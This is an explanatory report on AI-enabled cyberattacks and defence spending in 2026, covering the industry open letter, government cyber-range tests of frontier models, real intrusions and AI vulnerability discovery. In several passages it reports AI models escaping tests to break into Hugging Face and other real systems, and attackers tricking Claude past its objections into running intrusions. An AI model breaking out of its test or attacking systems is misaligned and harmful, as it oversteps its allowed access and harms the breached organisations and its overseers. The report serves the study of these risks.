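# Spending on cybersecurity to counter AI-enabled attacks, and whether critical systems are under-protected

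## What is the argument for spending more on cyber defence?

Cyber defence means keeping intruders out of computer systems, catching those who get in, and restoring service afterwards. Businesses, hospitals, water utilities and governments all spend money on it, paying for staff, software, outside help and the replacement of old machines. How much they should spend became a more pressing question in 2026, because AI models can now do a good part of an intruder's work. In April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for a general release. The security technologist Bruce Schneier recounts this in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security. By the end of August more than 100 companies had signed an open letter calling for a surge in defence.

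### One flaw, from discovery to repair

The argument depends on a few terms, which an invented example can explain. Suppose a small company sells a booking program to hospitals. In 2021 one of its programmers adds a page where patients can read their test results. The program checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the results belong to that visitor. This is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. A hospital that leaves an administrator's password at its factory setting also has a vulnerability, and rewriting the program would not fix it.

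Five years later a security researcher notices the gap and writes a short program that could collect every patient's results. The program is an *exploit*, a working way to use the vulnerability. The flaw is a *zero-day* because the maker doesn't know about it and so has had zero days to prepare. (The term also covers flaws that attackers use before a fix exists.) She tells the maker privately and agrees to publish nothing until a fix is out or a deadline passes, which is called *coordinated disclosure*. Five weeks later the maker releases a *patch*, a change to the program that removes the vulnerability. On the same day the flaw receives a numbered entry in the public international list of disclosed vulnerabilities. Both the list and each entry are called a *CVE*, and hospitals, security firms and government agencies use the number to confirm they mean the same flaw.

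A patch protects a hospital only once someone installs it. One hospital does so overnight, while another takes 47 days because its only technician tests every update on a spare machine and can take the booking system offline on just one Sunday a month. In the meantime, a criminal can read the CVE entry and compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what changed. Until the slower hospital installs the patch, it is worse off than before the patch was released, because anyone can now find out where the flaw is.

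AI can help researchers and thieves find flaws faster, and it can speed up the writing of exploits and the drafting of patches. It does much less to help technicians find time to install those patches. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that AI keeps shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation (*Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, published by the US National Security Agency, 2026). A month earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates (*British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, The Record).

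### Five premises and a conclusion

Companies, officials and researchers each argue for parts of the case. Put together, it has five premises.

1. AI makes attacks cheaper and puts them within reach of more people. Nadya Bliss, who directs a security institute at Arizona State University, observed in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026) that a sophisticated attack used to need a fairly sophisticated attacker. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, likewise describes a fall in the expertise, time and resources that such attacks need.
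2. Essential services have weak defences. These are the services whose failure harms the public, such as hospitals, water, power, payments and local government. Many run old systems with few security staff.
3. The same AI lets defenders find flaws and fix them. A model that could find the hole in the booking program for a thief could find it for the maker first. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a BIS bulletin that gives its authors' own views, calls swift use of frontier models (the most capable of their time) to review code and fix vulnerabilities "essential".
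4. Defenders have the better models only for a limited time. The leading developers offer "trusted access", which means that vetted defenders can use a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot. Rivals catch up, however, and some of them release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Schneier puts any American lead at a few months. The Five Eyes agencies expected such abilities to become broadly available within the year, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*.
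5. Those who cannot pay for their own defence need others to pay. A town's waterworks may be unable to afford a security team at any price the market offers, and an attack on it would hurt people who had no say in its budget.

The conclusion is that governments and companies should spend heavily on defence, and do it now.

The argument for spending more rests on four claims. Weak systems are cheap to attack, and defenders can use money and AI to reduce the danger. The spending is urgent because defenders have only a short lead over attackers, and it would fall to governments and AI companies because water utilities can't afford it. Any one of these claims could fail while the others hold. Without the short lead, the case would support steady investment over a decade instead of a surge this year. If AI helps defenders find flaws but hospitals still install fixes one Sunday a month, money spent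 on finding flaws will mostly produce a longer list of unfixed ones.

Even if all five premises are true, the argument also lacks an estimate of future losses and of how much loss the next million pounds of spending would prevent. The premises make a decent case for doing more and starting soon, but justifying spending "heavily" would require those estimates.

### The letter of 27 August

The most prominent argument for spending more on cyber defence is *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published with its co-signatories on 27 August 2026. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The letter starts from three principles: present security practice will not be enough, more defenders should have AI with cyber skills, and the response must be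 collective. It then addresses four groups.

They write that every organisation should treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident that takes priority over everything except critical business operations. That means fixing the most dangerous weaknesses first, checking that the fixes work, and demanding better security in whatever the organisation buys or builds, including AI-written code. They suggest using cheaper AI models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. If a patch would interrupt an essential service, the operator should add other protections around the flaw and check that they work.

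They want security companies and their technology partners to continuously test defences against frontier AI, share intelligence about threats, and give hands-on help to the operators of critical infrastructure. They want governments to coordinate the response and pay for defence, "starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act". Governments should also widen trusted access, give hospitals, water utilities and local governments capable defensive AI, and penalise attackers. Frontier AI companies should provide model access, "significant funding" and training, make AI agents traceable, and share tools with groups that include open-source maintainers, who are often unpaid.

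The letter gives no spending figure, only the word "significant". TechInformed, in *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*, pointed out that the signatories set no deadlines, binding requirements or investment amounts, and did not specify which of them would provide the help or when. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* made the same observation. The signatories propose measuring how many organisations have protection, how quickly defenders contain attacks, and whether fixes work, but they set no targets for these measures. A company could therefore sign the letter and change nothing without breaking a promise. A week later OpenAI, one of the signatories, pledged $1 billion, largely as subsidised access to its own cyber models (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

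### Who signed, and what they sell

The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the security company CrowdStrike and the card networks Visa and Mastercard, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) also lists IBM, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. It reports the call for public money alongside the Trump administration's cuts to America's civilian cyber agency, which lost about a third of its staff.

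The security blog flyingpenguin checked the 116 names then on the list and found no hospitals, water utilities or governments. Of the 108 signatories it could verify, 87 were American. The post overstates its case when it claims that none of the sectors the letter names as potential victims signed, since its own table lists Deutsche Telekom, Lumen and Cloudflare, which run a fair amount of the "infrastructure that powers the internet". The blog's author also promotes a rival tool, and the list had grown past 150 names a week later. The absence of hospitals doesn't prove much either, since they rarely sign technology companies' letters at short notice. Still, the count shows that the early signatories were mostly sellers of AI, security and computing, along with some of their larger customers.

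In Alger (2026), *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI’s Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense*, Chris Hughes of Noma Security noted that cloud providers, AI labs and security vendors all gain revenue when businesses make security a priority. John Gallagher of Viakoo compared a company that releases ever more capable models while warning of disaster to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". Donald McFarlane, an adviser to Xcape, told CPO Magazine, in *OpenAI: “Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*, that he saw a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in the call. He wanted the signatories to risk their own money first, and public funds to cover basics such as backups and taking industrial controllers off the public internet before anyone adds AI. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information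 Security asked why companies that earn billions from security do not give some services free to towns that cannot pay.

The labs had just lost control of their own agents, and Jake Williams of IANS Research suspected them of turning "we screwed up" into a story in which AI-powered break-ins are inevitable and nobody in particular is to blame.

These critics also have interests, since Hughes and Gallagher both work for security vendors. Gallagher's preferred remedy, automated repair across all kinds of connected devices, is close to his employer's business. Both doubt the letter's motive and remedy, but neither disputes the threat. Hughes expects widespread AI-enabled attacks, and Gallagher calls the letter's technical premise sound. Some evidence supports their doubts about the remedy, because signatories have already linked the letter to their own products. Sophos tied its support to its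 work to put frontier models into its security products, and TechInformed reports that 1Password pointed to its integrations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools.

### Bodies with nothing to sell

Sellers have an interest in making this argument, so it is worth checking other sources, and there are several. The Five Eyes agencies were just as blunt about timing two months before the letter: "The timeline is not years, it is months." *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund, describes AI as making the discovery of vulnerabilities, and potentially their exploitation, faster, more frequent and broader.

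The fullest independent treatment is *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a short review for people who must decide soon, published by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The Academies are private nonprofit institutions that advise on public policy, and a family philanthropic fund paid for the review. Its experts expect AI to help attackers before it helps defenders. They argue that society needs a higher baseline of security, with better software, stronger everyday practice, faster response and more intelligence sharing. Controls on model access and chip exports may delay attackers, but the experts doubt these controls will last once capable models have spread around the world. They therefore think long-term security depends on systems that can withstand attack, which require investment.

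The National Academies experts also point to the late 1990s, when companies rushed to connect their computers to the internet. Companies could easily show what a new product did but could hardly show how secure it was, so security came second. Major break-ins eventually led to secure coding practices, reporting rules, a security profession and cyber insurance. The experts conclude that such gaps can persist for a long time and that incentives are critical to closing them. Bliss, one of the co-authors, stressed in Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, that without the right incentives security will keep getting less attention than new capability.

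This differs from the August letter, whose signatories ask for money, access and urgency but not for regulation or legal liability. Hughes had complained that such calls to action do not change what a business finds profitable. The consultation is also more cautious. Its terms of reference rule out formal findings and recommendations, and its experts warn that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in attack or defence. It supports investment in general but does not endorse a spending surge of any particular size.

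The government agencies are more cautious about what to buy. The NSA text recommends exposing fewer systems, patching faster, retiring unsupported equipment, tightening access and rehearsing for incidents, and describes these steps as "not new". The agencies add that success "will not come from having the most tools". New Zealand's NCSC, in *Frontier AI* (2026), tells network defenders that effective security controls remain the best line of defence. Whitehouse's warning about the patch wave, as quoted in The Record, concerned AI used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", a narrower group than the signatories seem to have in mind.

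Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are the most cautious, in the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts guided the review, which makes no policy recommendations. It found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. It could not establish that AI had raised the overall scale or severity of attacks, partly because a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection. When the report came out in February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world, but by July OpenAI's models had carried one out against Hugging Face. Their doubt about causes holds up better, because the fact that models have become more capable does not show how many of last year's break-ins would have happened without AI.

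The conclusions these bodies share are also less independent than they look. Bengio and colleagues take much of their evidence of misuse from AI developers' own security reports, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the report's industry reviewers. The Five Eyes agencies presumably see attacks that the public does not, but CyberScoop noted that they cited no classified sources. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the agencies' "months" estimate rests on their own knowledge and how much on what the labs have said publicly.

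## How well can AI attack computer systems, and who is using it to do so?

AI models are far better at attacking simulated networks than they were at the start of 2026, and criminals and spies have used them to attack real ones. So far the harm has grown much more slowly than the test scores. In a test, a developer or government institute has a model attack a practice target and records how far it gets. After a real attack, investigators reconstruct what the intruder did and guess how much of it AI did.

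### What a test measures

Most of the public test results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has measured AI models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model must find and use the weakness to read it. Marking is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. Each exercise tests one skill, such as taking a program apart to learn how it works. AISI aims the hardest exercises at the level of people with ten or more years of security experience.

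A cyber range is a simulation of a whole network. The model starts at the edge with a goal and has to break into one machine, use what it finds there to reach others, and recover when something fails. This is closer to a real intrusion, which can take skilled people days or weeks.

Completing a chain of attack steps is much harder than completing any one of them. If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, and each works 95% of the time, the whole attack works about 19% of the time (0.95³²). If each step works 98% of the time, the whole attack works about 52% of the time. These figures are rough because real models can retry a failed step, but they show why a small gain in reliability can turn a model that rarely finishes a cyber range into one that often does.

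### From Mythos to Astra

The AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model solved expert-level capture-the-flag exercises 73% of the time (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level.

Mythos was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is a better way to compare models than the number of complete runs.

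An earlier version of Mythos failed on Cooling Tower, a test range that includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It never got past the range's ordinary office computers, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack plant machinery. Within weeks, a newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported in May. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete a full range. AISI took this as a sign that more than one family of models was improving, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

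The Last Ones is an easy target. AISI deliberately built an attack route into it and gave the model access to the network at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

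The AI Security Institute (AISI) then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted way in, so a model has to find its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

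| Model | Results published | Range | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
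| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened cyber range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Almost any criminal could easily afford a few hundred dollars. Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the range, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) pointed out that this compares passing a test with making one. AISI did not publish a time for human attackers on the same range, so the saving over skilled people is unknown.

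The models' methods of getting in may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the "risk calculus for all organisations".

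### What the December test left out

The test's biggest omission was human defenders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to watch for intruders and remove them. Real companies often catch a break-in halfway, when an analyst notices odd behaviour and disconnects a machine. A model that spends 15 hours running experiments on a network might be easy to notice, and the test gave it no reason to avoid detection. AISI therefore has no evidence on whether the Astra models could stay hidden, keep their access or do lasting damage on a live network.

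A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they started in a position like that of an intruder already inside the network. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from inside but weak evidence that they can break in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

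The other simplifications are smaller. The software lacked recent updates, and AISI had turned off one layer of Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old equipment. Thesis9 notes that a small, tidy network is easier to navigate but offers attackers fewer ways in. Most hospitals would, if anything, be easier to attack than Zero Energy in this respect.

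AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve it. That is fair as a description of raw ability, but the model could do worse in a monitored network, where an attack can fail for reasons the test didn't include.

AISI's results also don't show what a member of the public can do with the models, because AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. In its account of GPT-6.2 Astra's development, OpenAI reported that the model, with safeguards on, refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI wrote the tests itself, and a determined attacker can ask more than once. OpenAI offers the more permissive version of Astra only through trusted access.

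### Turning known flaws into exploits

Cyber ranges test a whole intrusion, but ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, covers only the step of turning a description of a known vulnerability into a working exploit. All 41 tasks concern the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Models earn partial credit for reaching milestones on the way to full control.

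AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used this test in July to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, while the most capable American models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

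These figures were soon out of date. GPT-6 Astra later achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench in OpenAI's own testing, SecurityWeek reported. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* compares that result with the 39% the model scored when OpenAI rebuilt the test from flaws disclosed in the previous three months. The model may have seen the older flaws, or discussions of them, in its training data, which would inflate the first score. The newer flaws may also be harder. Either way, 39% is the better guide to how well the model can exploit a flaw in the weeks after it becomes public, when hospitals and utilities are still waiting to patch it.

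The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on its set of 226 challenges based on real systems. The model solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not solve the other 140, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk, the top tier of its own safety framework. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. AISI considers that Zero Energy supports the rating on the second criterion.

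### Attacks by criminals and states

Some of the best-known AI intrusions of 2026 were accidents. No malicious actor ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, and models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). These accidents are evidence that AI can break into systems outside the laboratory, but they don't show how criminals and spies use it.

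Anthropic disclosed the first large case in November 2025. A group that it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, including searching for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the next step at perhaps four to six points in each operation. The group broke into a few of the targets. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate their losses.

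Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services to the American government, describes this campaign in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) as conducted "almost entirely by AI". That is about right as a measure of labour, but a state chose the victims, built the system around the model and deceived the model about its purpose, all of which took more than a beginner's skill. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it reported finding login details that did not work and presented public information as secret.

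The breach of Mexican government bodies, which Bloomberg reported in February 2026, needed less organisation. Researchers at the Israeli company Gambit Security concluded that an unidentified attacker had used Claude, with some help from ChatGPT, against the federal tax authority and several other federal and state bodies around the turn of the year. The models looked for weaknesses, wrote programs and planned the next moves. The attacker chose the targets and kept pressing Claude after it at first objected. Gambit estimated that the attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer and voter records. Some of the bodies it named denied being breached, so the extent of the breach remains in dispute.

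Amazon's threat researchers described a third case the same month, the most informative of the three about attackers with little skill. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls (devices that guard the edge of a network) in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The intruders relied on weak passwords and on control pages left open to the internet, and Amazon did not see them exploit flaws in the firewalls themselves. When they met a properly defended network, they generally gave up and moved to an easier one.

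Attackers stole data or access in all three cases, but no service was reported to have gone down. Detailed public cases like these are biased towards Claude and ChatGPT, regardless of which models attackers prefer overall. Anthropic knows what happened in the first case because the attackers used its model on its computers. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no AI company sees the conversation, and investigators have to infer the model's role from traces in the victim's network.

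Reports from the second half of 2026 cover more victims in less detail. Booz Allen mentions that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. In November the NCSC said that organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks". This software lets an AI model carry out an intrusion step by step, and its makers designed it for testing defences. The framework drawing the most attention was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

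The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get, but that the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed. This closely matches the Amazon case. It fits the premise that AI makes attacks cheaper, but so far gives little support to the idea that AI lets ordinary criminals break into places that used to be safe.

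### Are attacks increasing?

Intrusion activity reportedly rose by only about 4% in the year to June 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos nine months into that period, so the figure is a poor test of the newest models, but it does cover the Chinese and Mexican campaigns and a long stretch when capable AI was cheap and popular.

By late September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning in June, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks, as Martin noted. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials pointed to the surge in newly found vulnerabilities, but experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three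 weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

The two November statements are compatible. If a gang that already broke into 20 companies a month starts using AI to do it, AI-assisted attacks rise by 20 a month and the total stays the same. The total could also be rising without showing it for months, because victims discover break-ins late and often keep quiet about them. Demand for help after break-ins is one early sign. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, cited in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026), say that agentic attacks and critical flaws are increasing this demand. Palo Alto Networks sells that help, so a second source would be useful.

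Another measure is how soon attackers use a flaw after its disclosure. Mandiant, Google's security-investigation business, calculated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that about 29% of the flaws it added to its list in 2025 had been attacked on or before the day their CVEs were published, up from about 24% a year earlier. Both measures cover only flaws that were attacked. These are a small share of all disclosed flaws, so the five-day average does not describe a typical new flaw.

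Human attackers, better organised and equipped with ready-made tools, did most of the shortening of this gap, though people often attribute it to AI. The gap had already fallen to five days by 2023, and AISI found that even in the spring of 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Because the average is already down to days, AI cannot shorten it much further. AI would more likely increase the number of flaws under attack, including obscure ones that no human had thought worth the trouble. Experts had not yet seen that increase in early November.

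### Why harm lags behind capability

One explanation is that attackers don't need the new abilities. The security writer Adrian Sanabria argued in September that criminals want easy money, that years-old flaws still provide it, and that there was no sign of growing zero-day use (*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, 2026). He expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job. The NCSC's findings in November fit his account well, since the attackers it saw used AI for speed and volume but still exploited familiar weaknesses. In its annual review, the agency also says that in the longer run AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

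Another possible explanation for the limited harm is that most criminals lack access to the strongest models. In 2026 those models were restricted by refusals, monitoring and vetting, and most criminals used weaker ones. AISI got its results from models with their safeguards off, which few outsiders can get. Restricted access would limit harm only until similar models become available without such controls.

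The tests may also overstate what models can do to a defended organisation, because they leave out the people who watch for intruders. Breaking in is only part of a crime. An extortionist still has to frighten a victim into paying, collect the money and avoid arrest, and a cheaper break-in does little to help with these.

If old weaknesses are enough for attackers, harm will depend on how many of them remain unfixed, and a hospital will gain more from fixing them than from preparing for an AI that invents new attacks. If attackers are held back by lack of access to capable models, harm could jump when the next strong open-weight model appears. The evidence to December favours the first explanation for ordinary crime, but it is of little use for judging states, which can be patient and have good reason to hide a zero-day that works.

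### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Defenders' head start depends on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this lag by matching each leading open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on narrow tasks, but on cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 found a six-month lag in general ability, placing the model level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

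Kimi K3 followed in July, and Moonshot planned to release its files by the end of that month. It reached step 17 of the range The Last Ones on average, about where Opus 4.6 had been five months earlier. It finished the range in one of ten attempts, a hundred days after Mythos became the first model to finish it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Running these models is cheap. AISI priced a full-length range run at about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was weaker on ranges.

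If the same lag applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, an open-weight model able to beat Zero Energy would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could easily take longer. AISI warned that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the jumps that began with Mythos and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's failure to gain full control in any ExploitBench task suggests that they had not done so by July. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the measured lag is probably slightly too long.

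Defenders' head start can be longer or shorter than the lag. Some developers give defenders a model before the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos through Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for selected organisations. But attackers can also reach closed models by other routes, and the NCSC already lists illegal resellers of access among the reasons that attacks have become cheaper. A reasonable working estimate of the head start for a well-run network is 4 to 7 months. For a small network with weak defences, it was over by the summer of 2026, because Kimi K3 could already take over a simulated network of that kind.

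## How does AI find software vulnerabilities?

An AI model looks for vulnerabilities much as a skilled person does, by reading the code, guessing where something could go wrong, and testing the guess. Few people can do this well, and the automated tools that software makers relied on before 2025 missed whole kinds of flaws. AI helped raise the number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026 to more than 100,000 by November, more than double the total for 2025.

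### The older methods

The simplest way to find vulnerabilities is to read the source code, the text that programmers write, and look for mistakes. Good reviewers can catch almost any kind of flaw because they understand what the program is supposed to do, but they are slow. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, has about 40 million lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need roughly 70 years of full-time work to read it once. They would also miss a lot, since many flaws come from two distant pieces of code that each look fine alone.

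Static analysis uses a program to search source code for known bad patterns, such as copying a message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fits. The search is inexpensive and covers every line. But the tool often can't determine whether a suspicious line will ever receive dangerous data, so its designers have to choose between raising many false alarms and missing many flaws. Programmers who get many false alarms tend to ignore later warnings.

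Fuzzing means running a program on random input until it fails. Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin coined the name in the late 1980s, after a thunderstorm garbled his dial-up connection and the stray characters crashed the programs he was using. A modern fuzzer runs a program millions of times. When an input reaches code that earlier inputs had not, the fuzzer keeps that input and tries variations on it. A crash is hard to dispute because anyone can reproduce it by running the same program on the same input.

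Fuzzing depends on luck, however. If a program continues only when four bytes of the input have one particular value, a random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion (2³²) chance of matching it. Even a test that reaches a faulty line may miss the flaw, because the line may fail only in rare circumstances. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line that automated tests had run five million times.

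Neither kind of tool would have been much help to the company that sold the hospital booking program, because code that displays test results without checking whose they are looks like ordinary working code and doesn't crash.

### What a language model adds

A language model is trained on a great deal of code and on ordinary text about what programs are for. Given the booking program, it can infer from names and comments in the code that the page is meant to show patients only their own results, and notice that nothing on the page enforces this. The check might still be in another file, so the model can search the other files and test for the flaw on a private copy of the program with invented patients. If the flaw is real, the model writes a report explaining where it is, what an outsider could do with it, and often how to fix it. Otherwise, it revises its guess or moves on. It can also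 run the older tools and use their results to decide where to read next.

Testing each suspected flaw matters because most code is sound, so even a careful reader raises more false alarms than it finds real flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, its small self-contained pieces, and 20 of them contain a flaw. A model flags 18 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the sound functions, or about 200. Only 18 of its 218 reports, or 8%, are real. Now suppose an automatic check runs the program and discards any report whose predicted failure doesn't occur. If the check confirms 14 of the 18 real flaws and lets through one of the 200 false alarms, the maintainer receives 15 reports, 14 of them real, but never sees the other four real flaws the model found.

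Such a check works best for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space set aside for it, because testers can make the program stop as soon as this happens. The booking program keeps running when it makes an error, so someone first has to spell out the rule it should obey. A confirmed crash may also not affect security, for instance if only the program's owner could cause it.

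People still check important findings by hand, and they are much slower than the models. When Anthropic's researchers used Claude to look for flaws in the Firefox browser, one of them reproduced the first flaw on a separate virtual machine and two colleagues confirmed it before they reported it to Mozilla, the browser's maker. By then, according to Anthropic, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla encouraged the researchers to send all their findings in bulk without validating each one.

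### From contest to everyday use

In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which machines attacked and repaired small programs written for the event. Its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software and ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix flaws without human help. DARPA planted 70 flaws in the code for the final. The systems found 54 of them (77%, up from 37% in the semi-final a year earlier) and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted. Planted flaws make scoring easy but may be more obvious than programmers' accidental mistakes, so the 18 are stronger evidence, although nobody knows how many other real flaws the systems missed.

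Google's Big Sleep, built by Google DeepMind and the company's Project Zero security team, searches real software for previously unknown flaws. In late 2024 it found one in SQLite, a database program on most phones, before the faulty version was officially released. In July 2025 Google announced that its analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use another unknown SQLite flaw, and that Big Sleep had located it in time for a fix. A month later Google listed the first 20 flaws Big Sleep had found in open-source software. A human expert reviewed each report before it went out.

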